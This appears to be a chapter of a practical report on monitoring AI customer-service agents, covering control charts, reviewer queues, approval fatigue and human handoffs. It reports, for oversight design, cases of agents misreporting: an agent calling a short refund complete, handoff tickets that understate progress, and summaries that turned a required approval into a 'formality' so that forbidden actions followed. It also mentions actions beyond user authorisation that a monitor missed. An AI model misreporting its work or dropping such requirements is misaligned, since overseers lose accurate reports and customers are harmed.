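A control chart plots a number over time and raises an alarm when it moves further from its average than chance would normally explain. The limits are usually set three standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation measures ordinary variation. If the retailer's average refund is normally $60 and the daily average has a standard deviation of $2, the limits are $54 and $66. A faulty price table that adds $6 to every refund would move the daily average to about $66, giving roughly an even chance of an alarm each day and a 97% chance of at least one within five days.

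If the fault adds only $2, the chart would take about six weeks on average to detect it. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations from one day to the next, would typically detect it in about ten days. Neither chart can detect a fault that was there from the start, because the normal average already includes it. A holiday sale can also set off a false alarm.

Charting the agent's inputs as well as its results helps reveal silent failures. In another of Pandey's simulations, the share of incomplete answers from a data service rose from 4% to 58%, while accuracy fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. An alarm on incomplete answers would have fired long before accuracy fell enough to cause concern.

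Too many escalations are easy to notice because they fill the queue, but too few can be a worse sign. In Shaikh's simulation, for example, the escalation rate fell when more failing tasks looked like successes. If the retailer's agent normally escalates 8% of its 10,000 daily cases, the count should vary by chance between about 720 and 880 a day. A count of 600 could mean that confidence scores have become inflated, that a trigger has stopped working, or that a new model is better than the old one. An audit would help determine which explanation is right.

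The total number of escalations can look normal even when one trigger has stopped working. Suppose the monitor for customer distress causes 60 of the 800 daily escalations and then fails. The total falls to 740, which is within the normal range, but a separate count for that trigger would fall from 60 to zero. Separate counts are less useful for rare triggers. A working trigger that fires once a week on average has about a 5% chance of not firing in a given three-week period.

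### Planted errors

The best way to test a rare trigger is to set it off deliberately. Wu does this with every new check by introducing the violation it should catch, confirming that the check fires, and then undoing the change. In one such test, a check passed when it should have failed. The software had been looking for the code of some checks in the wrong field, so for months it had run 67 checks with no code in them and recorded a pass every time.

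The retailer could submit a $5,000 refund request, a message from an invented customer asking for a person, and a delivery with no scan, then check that each one reaches the queue. The test cases must not move real money, and staff should remove them from the daily totals.

Planted errors can also measure how well the auditor catches errors. If staff add 20 known errors to the audit and the auditor catches ten, r is about 50%, and the audit needs twice as many cases. With only 20 planted errors, though, the true figure could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The planted errors should resemble real ones. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tests an AI reviewer on short financial summaries, planted mistakes such as a figure from an earlier period, another company's figure or transposed digits.

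Planting errors may also keep auditors alert. When errors are rare, people become more inclined to pass cases and miss a larger share of the errors, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same mix of cases can share this bias, so a second auditor may not catch the errors the first one missed. Its field experiment tested whether feedback on a different mix of cases with known answers changes people's decisions.

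People can only plant errors they have thought of, so planted errors wouldn't have helped with the 12 incidents in Wu's study that involved something nobody had thought to check.

### Detecting failures as they happen

The methods described so far mostly find a failure after it has done some damage. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues for automated monitors that follow an agent's actions as they happen and, when something looks wrong, stop the agent or escalate to a person. The need for such monitoring depends on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much freedom the agent's tools and memory give it.

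For the retailer, finding the fault after two hours instead of 14 days would cut the loss from $56,000 to about $330. But Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a poorly calibrated monitor may overwhelm staff with alerts or miss critical failures.

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, divide the cost of monitoring into storing records, running checks and having people review alerts. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more heavily and recording only what matters. Their best example of a saving is Anthropic's classifiers, which check a model's outputs for policy violations and used to add 23% to computing costs. Anthropic cut that to about 1% by running a light check on every output and the expensive check only on the small share that looked risky.

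If each of the retailer's cases uses 10 cents of computing, a 23% overhead costs about $84,000 a year and a 1% overhead costs $3,650. With one $56,000 failure a year, only the cheaper monitor would pay for itself. These percentages are only a rough guide, because checking refunds differs from checking for forbidden content.

Srikumar and Nguyen also argue that restricting what agents can do is no substitute for monitoring them, because restrictions work only for failures that someone has predicted. This is true, but automated monitors have a milder form of the same problem, as Wu's governance checks show. A monitor that reads only the conversation may also be misled by a confident closing message, as Advani's judges were, so it should at least have access to the payment records.

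### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

A stop rule is a condition that halts the whole agent instead of escalating one case. Writing it in advance is best, because staff looking at an ambiguous chart will be tempted to wait another day. The retailer might stop refunds after three audited errors with the same cause, or after two days in a row outside the chart's limits.

The cost comparison is similar to the one for a single case. Suppose a day's pause costs $1,000 in overtime and slower service, while the suspected fault costs $4,000 a day. A pause is then worthwhile if the fault is more than 25% likely to be real.

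Someone also has to be available to act on the rule. The business publication Senior Executive recommends a target response time, a person with standing authority to halt the work, and a recovery process that staff have rehearsed. Experts cited by DigitalToday add that stopping an AI system can mean halting several workflows at once. If the café's supplier stops only its service agent, the finance agent may keep issuing credit notes from the same faulty price table. Blocking the payments themselves, including any already scheduled, is safer.

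Stopping the agent completely leaves customers waiting, so companies usually need a safe mode. The agent could keep looking up orders and drafting refunds while people approve the payments, or it could pay only refunds under $50 and queue the rest.

Fallbacks can become silent failures too. Pandey describes an overloaded system that switched to a simpler model with incomplete data to answer on time. Response times stayed within target while the decisions got worse. In Wu's system, one component ran in a fallback mode for five days because nobody read the log entry that recorded it. A system should alert a person when a fallback starts, and again every day until someone ends it.

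Next, staff must find out when the fault began and which cases it affected. For each action, they need a record of the data used, the model version and the checks that ran. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) links slower detection and mistakes about the cause to missing records of how one step depended on another. If the start date is unclear, staff can audit a day in the middle of the suspect period, then a day in the middle of whichever half contains the start, and so on. Four audits are enough to search 14 days, provided each is large enough to reveal the fault.

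Restoring the database to an earlier state doesn't reverse effects outside it, such as the money and emails that customers have already received. Errors can also persist in records that the agent uses later. For example, a customer who received three mistaken refunds may set off the trigger for unusual patterns, so staff also have to correct the customer's history.

Some errors aren't worth reversing. If the retailer issues 400 refunds a day for 14 days and each is $6 too high, it overpays by $33,600. Asking 5,600 customers to return $6 each would probably cost more than that in staff time and goodwill. But the retailer has to find and pay the customers whose valid refunds the agent refused, because they may not know about the mistake.

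The repair should also address whatever hid the failure. Wu divides each incident into the event that started it, the flaw that spread it and the gap that concealed it. Whenever a problem came back, the earlier fix had addressed only the starting event. Correcting the price table would end the retailer's overpayments, but without a chart of the average refund, the next faulty table could go unnoticed for just as long.

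## What reviewers can handle

An escalation protects a company only if a person reviews the case in time. The wait depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are, and it grows much faster than their workload.

### How long a case waits

Suppose the café's supplier has one reviewer, who can handle ten cases an hour. If eight cases arrive per hour, a case takes half an hour on average from arrival to decision. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two hours. The formula, in hours, is:

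average time = 1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

An agent that handles 100 complaints an hour and escalates 8% of them sends the reviewer eight cases an hour. The reviewer spends an average of six minutes on each case, and the rest of the delay is waiting. A queue forms even though the reviewer can review cases faster than they arrive on average, because cases come in bunches and the reviewer can't use idle time to work on cases that haven't arrived yet. If someone raises the confidence threshold slightly and the agent escalates 9.5%, the total delay, including review, quadruples.

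The formula assumes a single reviewer, cases that arrive independently at a steady average rate, exponentially distributed handling times (many short cases and a few long ones), and no case that leaves the queue undecided. Real queues break some of these assumptions. For example, when a van breaks down, thirty cafés complain at once, which makes waits longer. The two-hour wait is a long-run average that takes weeks of working time to build up, so a day that starts with an empty queue will usually see shorter waits. At ten or more arrivals an hour, there is no long-run average because the queue keeps growing.

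A more general formula, which Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, take from queueing theory, allows for any pattern of handling times. Let b be the share of time the reviewer is busy, and v the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its average. The average wait before the reviewer opens a case is:

b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 + v) ÷ 2 × average handling time

The table adds the six minutes of handling to this wait.

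| Arrivals per hour | Every case takes six minutes (v = 0) | Exponential pattern (v = 1) | A few very long cases (v = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 minutes | 30 minutes | 54 minutes |
| 9 | 33 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 54 minutes |
| 9.5 | 1 hour 3 minutes | 2 hours | 3 hours 54 minutes |

Escalated cases probably belong towards the right of the table because they vary so much in length. A missing signature takes a minute, while a disputed delivery can take an hour. Sending the long cases to a separate specialist would help the other cases.

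When 9.5 cases arrive an hour, adding a second reviewer cuts the average time per case from two hours to under eight minutes. Sharing a queue also helps. Combining two reviewers' separate queues of 9.5 cases an hour into one queue of 19 cuts the average time per case from two hours to about one.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, calculates reviewers' workload as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. When the workload exceeds the time reviewers have, some items go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and people catch fewer errors either way. Naito cites research on patent examiners. When they had fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents had lower average validity. Hiring only postpones the problem if the work keeps growing. At 30% growth a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays it by 2.6 years. Naito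 is discussing fields where anyone can submit work, such as patents and court filings. A company has more control, because it sets the thresholds that send cases to its reviewers.

### A price for congestion

The basic rule escalates a refund when the expected loss from acting is higher than the review cost. The supplier's $6 review cost covers the reviewer's work and the case's own delay, but each case also delays the ones behind it. Under the assumptions of the simple queue, with a capacity of ten cases an hour, one more case adds this many hours to the waits of the others:

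arrivals ÷ (10 − arrivals)²

Multiplying this by the cost of an hour's delay gives a congestion price, which the supplier adds to the $6. The table uses assumed costs of $0.50 per case for an hour's delay and $60 for a wrong refund.

| Arrivals per hour | Hours added to other cases | Congestion price | Escalate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | $1.00 | 88% |
| 9 | 9 | $4.50 | 83% |
| 9.5 | 38 | $19.00 | 58% |

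For example, a refund at 85% confidence has an expected loss of $9. Reviewing it costs $7 at eight arrivals an hour and $10.50 at nine, so a person should review it on the quieter day and the agent should handle it on the busier one. The agent is no more accurate on the busier day, but the supplier accepts more errors because the reviewer's time has become more valuable.

The supplier should change its threshold by less than the bottom row suggests, because a threshold of 58% would reduce escalations, shorten the queue and bring the congestion price back down. The supplier needs a threshold that produces roughly the arrival rate used to calculate it, and the easiest way to find one is to adjust the threshold a few points at a time. Cases that the law reserves for a person, or that exceed a fixed limit, should go to the reviewer regardless of the congestion price.

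### Why busy reviewers check less

Reviewers may apply a congestion price of their own. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a human team receives AI drafts, and any error that escapes its checks comes back later as extra work. After a quick look, the reviewer estimates the risk that a draft is wrong and checks it properly only if that risk is above:

price of reviewer time ÷ (checking skill × cost of an escaped error)

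Checking skill is how much an hour of checking reduces the remaining risk. This threshold is on risk instead of confidence, so it rises with congestion, while the supplier's threshold falls. In both cases, fewer cases get a check.

In the paper's worked example, risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. The average wait rises from 45 minutes to an hour and 46 minutes. The reviewer's risk threshold rises from 10.6% to 32.9%, which means the reviewer checks only drafts with confidence below 67%, instead of those below about 89%. By the paper's formula, a draft with a 30% chance of being wrong gets half an hour of checking before the change and none after.

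The model therefore predicts that busy reviewers check fewer outputs, and spend less time on each check, just when more outputs are wrong. They do this because, given the trade-offs, skipping some checks is the best they can do for the queue as a whole, not because they are careless. Bartolucci and Vivo chose the example's parameters for illustration, so it shows the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size in a real office.

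For the supplier, this would mean that the system escalates every refund below its 90% threshold, but a busy reviewer adds a second, unofficial threshold by approving the safer-looking ones without reading them. The records would still show that a person approved each one. Lowering the system's threshold during a rush would be better, because the supplier would at least know which refunds nobody had checked.

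The same model shows why average handling time is a poor measure of AI assistance. In another example, a task takes an average of an hour by hand and 51 minutes of human time with AI, but 15% of the AI drafts contain errors that are missed and take a long time to repair. When one task arrives every two hours, the average wait is 42 minutes with AI and 33 minutes without it. AI shortens the wait only if the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time without it.

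### Choosing cases when capacity is limited

When there are several reviewers, the system also has to decide who gets which case. Suppose reviewer A is right on 98% of bank account changes and 95% of refunds, while reviewer B is right on 70% and 92%. One case of each kind comes in, and each reviewer has time for one. If the system considers only the refund, it assigns that case to A and leaves the account change to B, for an expected 1.65 correct decisions out of two. Swapping the assignments raises that to 1.90.

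Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, tested this kind of assignment on suspected fraud in synthetic bank account applications. Nine simulated analysts and one automatic classifier, each with a caseload limit, shared the suspicious cases. One model estimated the probability of fraud, and a second estimated how likely each analyst was to be right on each case. The second model needed only one analyst's past decision per case, which is all that most companies have. An optimisation program then assigned a whole batch at once to maximise the expected number of correct decisions within everyone's limits. The models gave more weight to the costlier kind of mistake.

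The method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. Compared with random assignment, the saving ranged from 1% to 19% across six scenarios, and the smallest could easily be due to chance. In the scenarios where rejecting an honest applicant cost least, the second model did worse than guessing at ranking an analyst's decisions by how likely they were to be right. Alves and colleagues also warn that the best analyst may get the hardest cases and end up with a worse record than other analysts. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly assigned cases so that their records can be compared fairly.

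Assigning cases well doesn't help if reviewers have too many. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites figures showing that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month in 2023, or four million posts each. Platforms usually send posts to review when their estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that a fixed range admits too many posts when reviewers are busy and too few when they are free. It also doesn't account for how much posts of the same kind differ, which determines how much human review can improve on a decision based on the average.

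In their model, the system can identify only a post's type, while a reviewer can see whether it is harmful. The algorithm first estimates the loss from letting the system decide alone, over the whole time people would see the post. It adds the post to the review queue if that loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting. When a reviewer is free, the algorithm picks a post from the type with the longest queue, adjusted for how hard each type is to review. Under this rule, the supplier might send a doubtful $50 refund to a person when two similar cases are waiting, but not when thirty are.

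The main result is an upper limit on regret, the extra loss compared with an ideal policy that has the same reviewers. If posts stay visible for four times as long, the algorithm's guaranteed limit on regret doubles. The same increase can quadruple regret if the AI decides everything or people review everything. In the worst case, regret at least doubles under any deterministic policy.

Both approaches need estimates of how often the agent is right, but the data for those estimates comes only from escalated cases, and only after a reviewer reaches them. If the agent happens to be right on a few early cases at 80% confidence, the system may stop escalating such cases and never collect the data that would show its estimate is too high.

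*To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a system in which a language model answers a stream of questions. The system uses the confidence level for each one to decide whether to accept the answer or queue the question for experts, who are always right. Each wrong answer, each review and each question waiting carries a penalty. The best policy escalates an answer when its accuracy is below a threshold that falls as the queue grows. With the penalties used in the tests, the basic rule would put that threshold at 75%, but the penalty for waiting lowers it to at most 69%, even with an empty queue.

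Since the true accuracies are unknown, the algorithm starts with a deliberately low estimate for each confidence level and raises it as expert answers come in. It then compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of a review plus the delay it would cause later. The low estimates lead to more escalations at first, which provide the expert answers the algorithm learns from. Its total regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if the accuracies are clearly above or below the threshold, and with the square root in the worst case. On medical exam questions, where the model's confidence was a very poor guide to accuracy, a policy that trusted the confidence scores had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best version of the algorithm. On maths questions, where confidence was more informative, that policy did about as well as the basic version.

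All three papers tested their methods on simulated reviewers, and two assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Still, a fairly crude version would capture the main idea. The supplier could set the threshold at 90% while fewer than five cases are waiting, lower it to 83% when there are five or more, and send reviewers only the mandatory cases once there are twenty. It would also need to have reviewers check a small random sample of the agent's other decisions to keep learning.

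### Approval fatigue

Even a reviewer with enough time may stop reading if nearly every case turns out to be fine. The best recent figures come from Anthropic's reporting on its own programming agent, Claude Code, and concern coding work.

Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one than new users and interrupt the agent more often, which Anthropic reads as active monitoring. The Decoder, a technology news site, puts more weight on how little the interruptions increased, from 5% to about 9% of turns. Some users may also approve fewer actions simply because they switched off a default setting they disliked. Anthropic found a similar pattern among the agents that its customers build on its models, where a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for highly complex ones. None of these figures measures how many mistakes people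 caught.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares manual approval with an automated check, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions before they run. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, one approval request in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

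The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, which may have made them careless. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have clicked faster from the start. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to explain easily.

Ordinary users approved 97% of requests. This doesn't prove fatigue by itself, because a perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requests were fine. It is more telling that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent showed them before it started work. People seem to look harder at one substantial question than at many small ones, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The supplier could try this by asking a reviewer to approve one plan for handling a van breakdown instead of approving thirty separate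 refunds.

The automated check also makes mistakes. In a test described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

### When a recommendation sways the reviewer

A proposed action saves the reviewer time, but it can lead them to approve a mistake they would have avoided if they had started from the evidence. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

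The effort finding applies to refunds. On many review screens, approving takes one click, while rejecting requires a written reason. Requiring a short reason for both would remove that difference.

It is less certain how strongly automation bias affects experienced staff. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies that gave experts realistic work found much weaker evidence of bias, and they include all four that found none. A refund clerk who knows the customers is probably less easily swayed than an online worker in a study, at least early in the day.

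*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Reviewers can make their own judgement before seeing the recommendation, see a range instead of a single figure, and give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. The company can keep workloads manageable and audit a sample of the cases where reviewers agreed.

Some of these remedies lengthen the queue. If judging each case before seeing the agent's answer raises the time per case from six minutes to eight, the reviewer can handle 7.5 cases an hour, and with eight arriving each hour the backlog keeps growing. If the reviewer judges first on a random tenth of cases, the average time from arrival to decision rises only from 30 minutes to about 36. The supplier would also learn how often the reviewer's independent answer differs from the agent's.

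### The handoff record

A reviewer who has to reconstruct a case from scratch will take much longer than six minutes. The record that comes with the handoff should therefore contain everything needed for the decision, as in the café's case:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | The owner's message, word for word: twelve boxes ordered, nine arrived |
| Evidence | Order for twelve boxes, invoice for $720, no delivery scan |
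| Actions taken | Looked for an earlier credit note and found none; told the owner that a person will decide; sent no money |
| Reason for escalation | Missing data: no delivery scan |
| Proposed action | Refund $180 to the original card |
| Deadline | 3 pm, then the duty manager |

Putting the proposal after the evidence, or hiding it until the reviewer has looked, reduces the risk of automation bias.

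Agents seem to be worst at recording what they have already done. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and blocked some of the tasks, for example by making the files read-only. The agents could hand the problem to a person with a written ticket. An AI judge found that the tickets almost always named the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified. If the record for a refund doesn't say whether the agent has already issued a credit note, the reviewer may pay the café twice. The system can fill in this field from its own logs instead of relying on the agent's account.

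When one agent summarises a record for another, the summary can also weaken the requirements in it. In Sun, Wang and colleagues' *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), one AI model correctly identified that a task lacked a required approval, a second wrote the handoff, and a third decided what to do. The handoff often still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality. After several rounds of summarising, 97.2% of handoffs no longer presented the approval as a condition for acting. When the original restriction reached the third model unchanged, that model never took a forbidden action.

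Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged handoffs by restoring four facts: that the action must stop, what is missing, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a separate comparison, restoring only the stop label also brought them to zero, while restoring only the missing requirement left them at 73.4%. For the café, "no delivery scan" is therefore a weaker instruction than "do not pay until the warehouse confirms the count". The readers in this study were AI models, whereas a person might ask what "formality" means, though a tired person might not.

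Responsibility for a case may change hands again when a shift ends. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), the person leaving proposes a handoff that lists each task's status, next action and obstacles, and the system reassigns the tasks once the recipient accepts. Acceptance shows that the recipient knows the work is now theirs, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act. Citigroup's covering desk, for example, left hundreds of alerts unanswered.

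### When no one answers

Every deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes. How often that rule applies depends on the queue. If the simple queue serves cases in order of arrival, the share still undecided after a given number of hours is:

e^(−(10 − arrivals) × hours)

With a one-hour deadline, 14% of cases are late when eight arrive an hour. When 9.5 arrive an hour, 61% are late if late cases stay in the queue, so a fallback written for rare emergencies would determine the outcome of most cases. To answer 95% of cases within an hour, the supplier can send its reviewer at most seven an hour, which leaves the reviewer idle 30% of the time. If a manager sees that idle time as waste and fills it with more cases, the fallback will be used more often.

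The simplest fallback is to keep the agent suspended until the person responds, as in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. This stops the agent from acting without approval, but the response may come too late, such as on Monday for a café that needs cups by Saturday. The facts can also change in the meantime. If another employee has already sent replacement boxes, approving the refund would compensate the owner twice, so the system should rerun its checks before it resumes.

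CHAP also lets an agent ask a person a question with a time limit and a default answer. In its example, a customer has two orders and mentions cancelling only one, so the agent offers a person a few options and uses the default if nobody answers in time. This works well when the default is easy to undo. Claude Code is stricter when it runs unattended. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in total, it would normally ask a person, but with nobody to ask, it ends the run.

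Blocking payments by default is usually right, because approving them by default would reward anyone who files a false claim at the busiest hour. To avoid making customers with valid claims wait, the supplier could instead credit the café's account once the deadline passes, since it can reverse the credit later. This suits a regular customer who will order again, but not a new one who may disappear.

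Whatever the default, the system should notify the customer of what happened and record that the deadline passed without a decision. If the record shows an ordinary approval or rejection, a manager can't tell that nobody reviewed the case. A rising share of missed deadlines is also an early sign that reviewers have more work than they can handle.

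## Handing customers over to human staff

A café owner chatting with an AI agent can ask for a person, lose patience or leave before anyone decides on the refund. Customer service therefore needs handoff triggers based on what the customer says and how the conversation is going, as well as on the refund itself. The table lists the main ones.

| Trigger | Example | Who should take over |
|---|---|---|
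| Request for a person | "Is there anybody I can talk to?" | The next free member of staff |
| Repeated failure | The owner explains for the third time that three boxes are missing | Someone who can change the order as well as look it up |
| Distress | The owner has a wedding to cater tomorrow and is close to tears | An experienced colleague, quickly |
| Vulnerability | The customer mentions a recent death or can't read the screen | Staff with special training |
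| Legal threat | "You'll hear from my lawyer" | Complaints or legal staff |
| Refund beyond authority | The owner wants $600 and the agent's limit is $500 | Someone who may approve $600 |

When a customer asks for a person, the agent should transfer them however confident it is, because the request isn't about the agent's ability. The agent can offer to keep helping while the customer waits, as long as the customer can decline.

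Distress and vulnerability overlap, but a vulnerable customer may be calm, so a monitor that detects only anger will miss them. After a legal threat, the agent should stop discussing who is at fault, since its messages may end up as evidence. If a customer requests a large refund, the agent should hand over before discussing an amount it can't approve. A limit on refund amounts doesn't catch small refunds that break the company's policy, as in the episode CNBC reported.

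### Counting failures instead of matching keywords

The simplest way to detect these situations is to search for keywords. A rule that escalates any message containing "person" will catch "let me speak to a person", but it will also escalate "the person who signed for it has left". It will also miss a customer who writes "still only nine boxes" three times.

*Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an escalation system at a financial platform. A language model reads each message, identifies the kind of problem and suggests whether the customer needs a person. Ordinary code then updates a record of how often the agent has asked for clarification and whether the customer has requested a handoff. The code uses this record, rather than the latest message alone, to decide whether to escalate. It also limits how many times the agent may ask for clarification.

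The record of failed attempts resets when the customer changes the subject, so that failures on one problem don't count towards the next. But if the threshold is three failures, a customer could have two failed attempts on each of four problems and never reach a person. A second counter covering the whole conversation would prevent this.

Counting makes less sense for requests for a person, because waiting for a second or third request forces customers to repeat themselves. Wu and colleagues don't publish their thresholds or measure how often the handoffs were right. In a review after launch, their system handled 89.5% of 1,508 conversations correctly, compared with 79.0% for an older system that relied only on searching help articles. Customers reached the two systems through different routes, so differences between the customers may explain some of the gap.

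A failure counter also needs a definition of failure. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) tests a rule that the agent must escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved request three times, in any wording. A message doesn't count if it adds a new question, a new condition or information that changes the situation. Models read 286 test conversations and judged whether the agent had followed the rule. GPT-5.4 nano was right 56% of the time, hardly better than guessing, and GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning was right 89%.

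*SCOPE* breaks such a rule into narrow questions for a small model and combines the answers with code. One question might be whether the customer has made the same request three times, and another whether the agent's last reply connects them to a person. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an inexpensive model, reached 91% using questions developed on GPT-5.4 nano. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 78% when given the whole rule at once, and cost about 46 times as much.

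The rule can still be questionable. In one of Mazza and Levi's examples, a customer asks three times for a refund on a blender that never arrived. The second time, the customer adds that the tracking page shows a delivery and a signature. This counts as new information, so the rule doesn't require escalation. The customer would probably disagree, and a disputed signature seems a good reason to involve a person. A company could add a separate trigger for it.

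One version of the *SCOPE* program also sensibly defines escalation as transferring the customer or opening a ticket for a human specialist. Giving out a phone number doesn't count, because the customer then has to start again.

### The Alibaba experiment

The best evidence on what happens after a handoff comes from Taobao, Alibaba's main online marketplace. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports a field experiment there in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent from 15 August, and the other 345 kept handling every chat themselves.

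The agent took only standardised problems, which made up less than 10% of chats. Each of its chats had a human supervisor, who was also serving other customers. One algorithm checked for frustration and another for requests the agent couldn't handle. The supervisor could also step in at any time.

In one example from the paper, a customer paid 653 but got back only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker then took over, found a service fee that the refund had left out, and returned the rest.

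Across all the standardised chats, those of workers with the agent were about 15% shorter than those of workers without it, and customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. To find the source of the drop, the researchers took 11,069 chats that the agent had handled under supervision and grouped them by how they went. They compared each with a similar chat that a worker without the agent had handled from the start.

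| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contact within seven days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm escalated for a technical reason | 44.1% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm escalated for an emotional reason | 8.6% | 50% longer | 0.928 lower | 6 points higher |
| Worker took over unprompted | 12.3% | 10% longer | 0.524 lower | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) |
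| No escalation | 35.0% | 48% shorter | 0.858 lower | No clear change |

(The paper gives the last group as 64.6% shorter. That figure is a difference in logarithms, which works out at about 48%, and the table converts the other lengths in the same way.)

Customers lost some time in technical escalations, but their ratings and rate of repeat contact were about the same as if a person had handled the whole chat. Emotional escalations went badly on every measure.

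More surprisingly, customers whose chats never reached a person rated the service almost as low as those in the emotional group. Yet they came back no more often than other customers, which suggests that the agent solved their problems about as well as a person would have. The paper attributes the low ratings to the agent's style of communication. Some of these chats may also have been missed escalations, where the customer was unhappy and the algorithm didn't detect it. Weighted by share of chats, the chats that never reached a person account for about two thirds of the total drop in ratings, while the emotional escalations account for less than a fifth.

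### Timing and staff effort

The paper's averages imply that customers had roughly seven exchanges with the agent before an emotional escalation, compared with about three before a technical escalation and between three and four before a worker stepped in unprompted.

Staff also seem to have put less effort into these chats. Workers sent an average of 8.9 messages after an emotional escalation and 10.0 after a technical one. A language model classified the workers' messages as proactive in 44% of the emotional cases and 57% of the technical ones. Its scores for seeking information and offering solutions were also lower in the emotional cases, but its scores for empathy were not. The paper's explanation is learned helplessness, meaning that workers stop trying because they think they have already lost the customer.

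Lower effort is a plausible explanation but not a certain one, because angry customers may also leave sooner, which would reduce the number of messages. The paper's other measures of effort are weaker evidence. Workers accounted for a smaller share of the exchanges after emotional escalations, but that follows almost automatically from taking over later. They also replied about a second more slowly, which could be chance. Pay may also have reduced effort, because workers were paid per chat for the standardised problems, whoever finished the chat, and the quality bonus seems to have applied only to the rest of their work. But that would affect all of the agent's chats, so it wouldn't explain why the emotional ones got the least effort.

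The comparisons between kinds of escalation are less reliable than the overall results because they rely on matching rather than random assignment. The researchers matched chats on twelve characteristics, including the type of problem, the worker's record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, but they couldn't match on what happened after that message. Everyone in the emotional group became frustrated, while many of the customers they were matched with never did. Some of the frustrated customers would have been just as unhappy with a person, so the AI agent's true effect on this group is probably smaller than 0.928 points.

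Workers may also have chosen to take over chats that were easier to rescue, so their better results don't prove that stepping in early helped. A company could test this by having its frustration monitor fire earlier in a random half of chats.

Only about 17% of all chats received a rating. The finding on repeat contact isn't entirely certain. For the standardised chats as a whole, the main analysis found a rise of 2.3 points that could be due to chance, while a second version that grouped the data by hour instead of by day found a clear rise of 2.5 points.

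The agent also dates from 2024. Models have improved so much since then that a current one would probably need far fewer technical escalations. How hard it is to calm a customer after seven fruitless exchanges depends less on the model.

The experiment found one benefit outside the agent's own chats. Workers who supervised the agent switched away less often from the customers they were serving themselves, and those customers rated them 0.091 points higher. A separate team that only supervised might notice trouble earlier, but the company would lose this benefit. The team's members would also spend all day with customers whom the agent had annoyed, and they could lose touch with ordinary cases.

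### Precision and recall at a bank

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. It asks questions, classifies the case and sends it to the right team. A second model checks for signs that the chat should stop, such as a customer who seems vulnerable or wants to end it. It then directs the customer to something more suitable, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team.

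The handoffs had a precision and a recall above 90%. Precision is the share of handoffs that were necessary. Recall is the share of customers needing a handoff who got one, so a recall of 92% means the system missed 8% of those customers. Atreya and colleagues don't publish the counts behind their figures, so the counts in the table are invented.

| | Test with 200 chats | Live service with 1,000 chats |
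|---|---|---|
| Needed a person, handed over | 92 | 46 |
| Needed a person, kept by the agent | 8 | 4 |
| Didn't need a person, handed over | 8 | 76 |
| Didn't need a person, kept by the agent | 92 | 874 |
| Precision | 92 of 100, or 92% | 46 of 122, or 38% |
| Recall | 92 of 100, or 92% | 46 of 50, or 92% |

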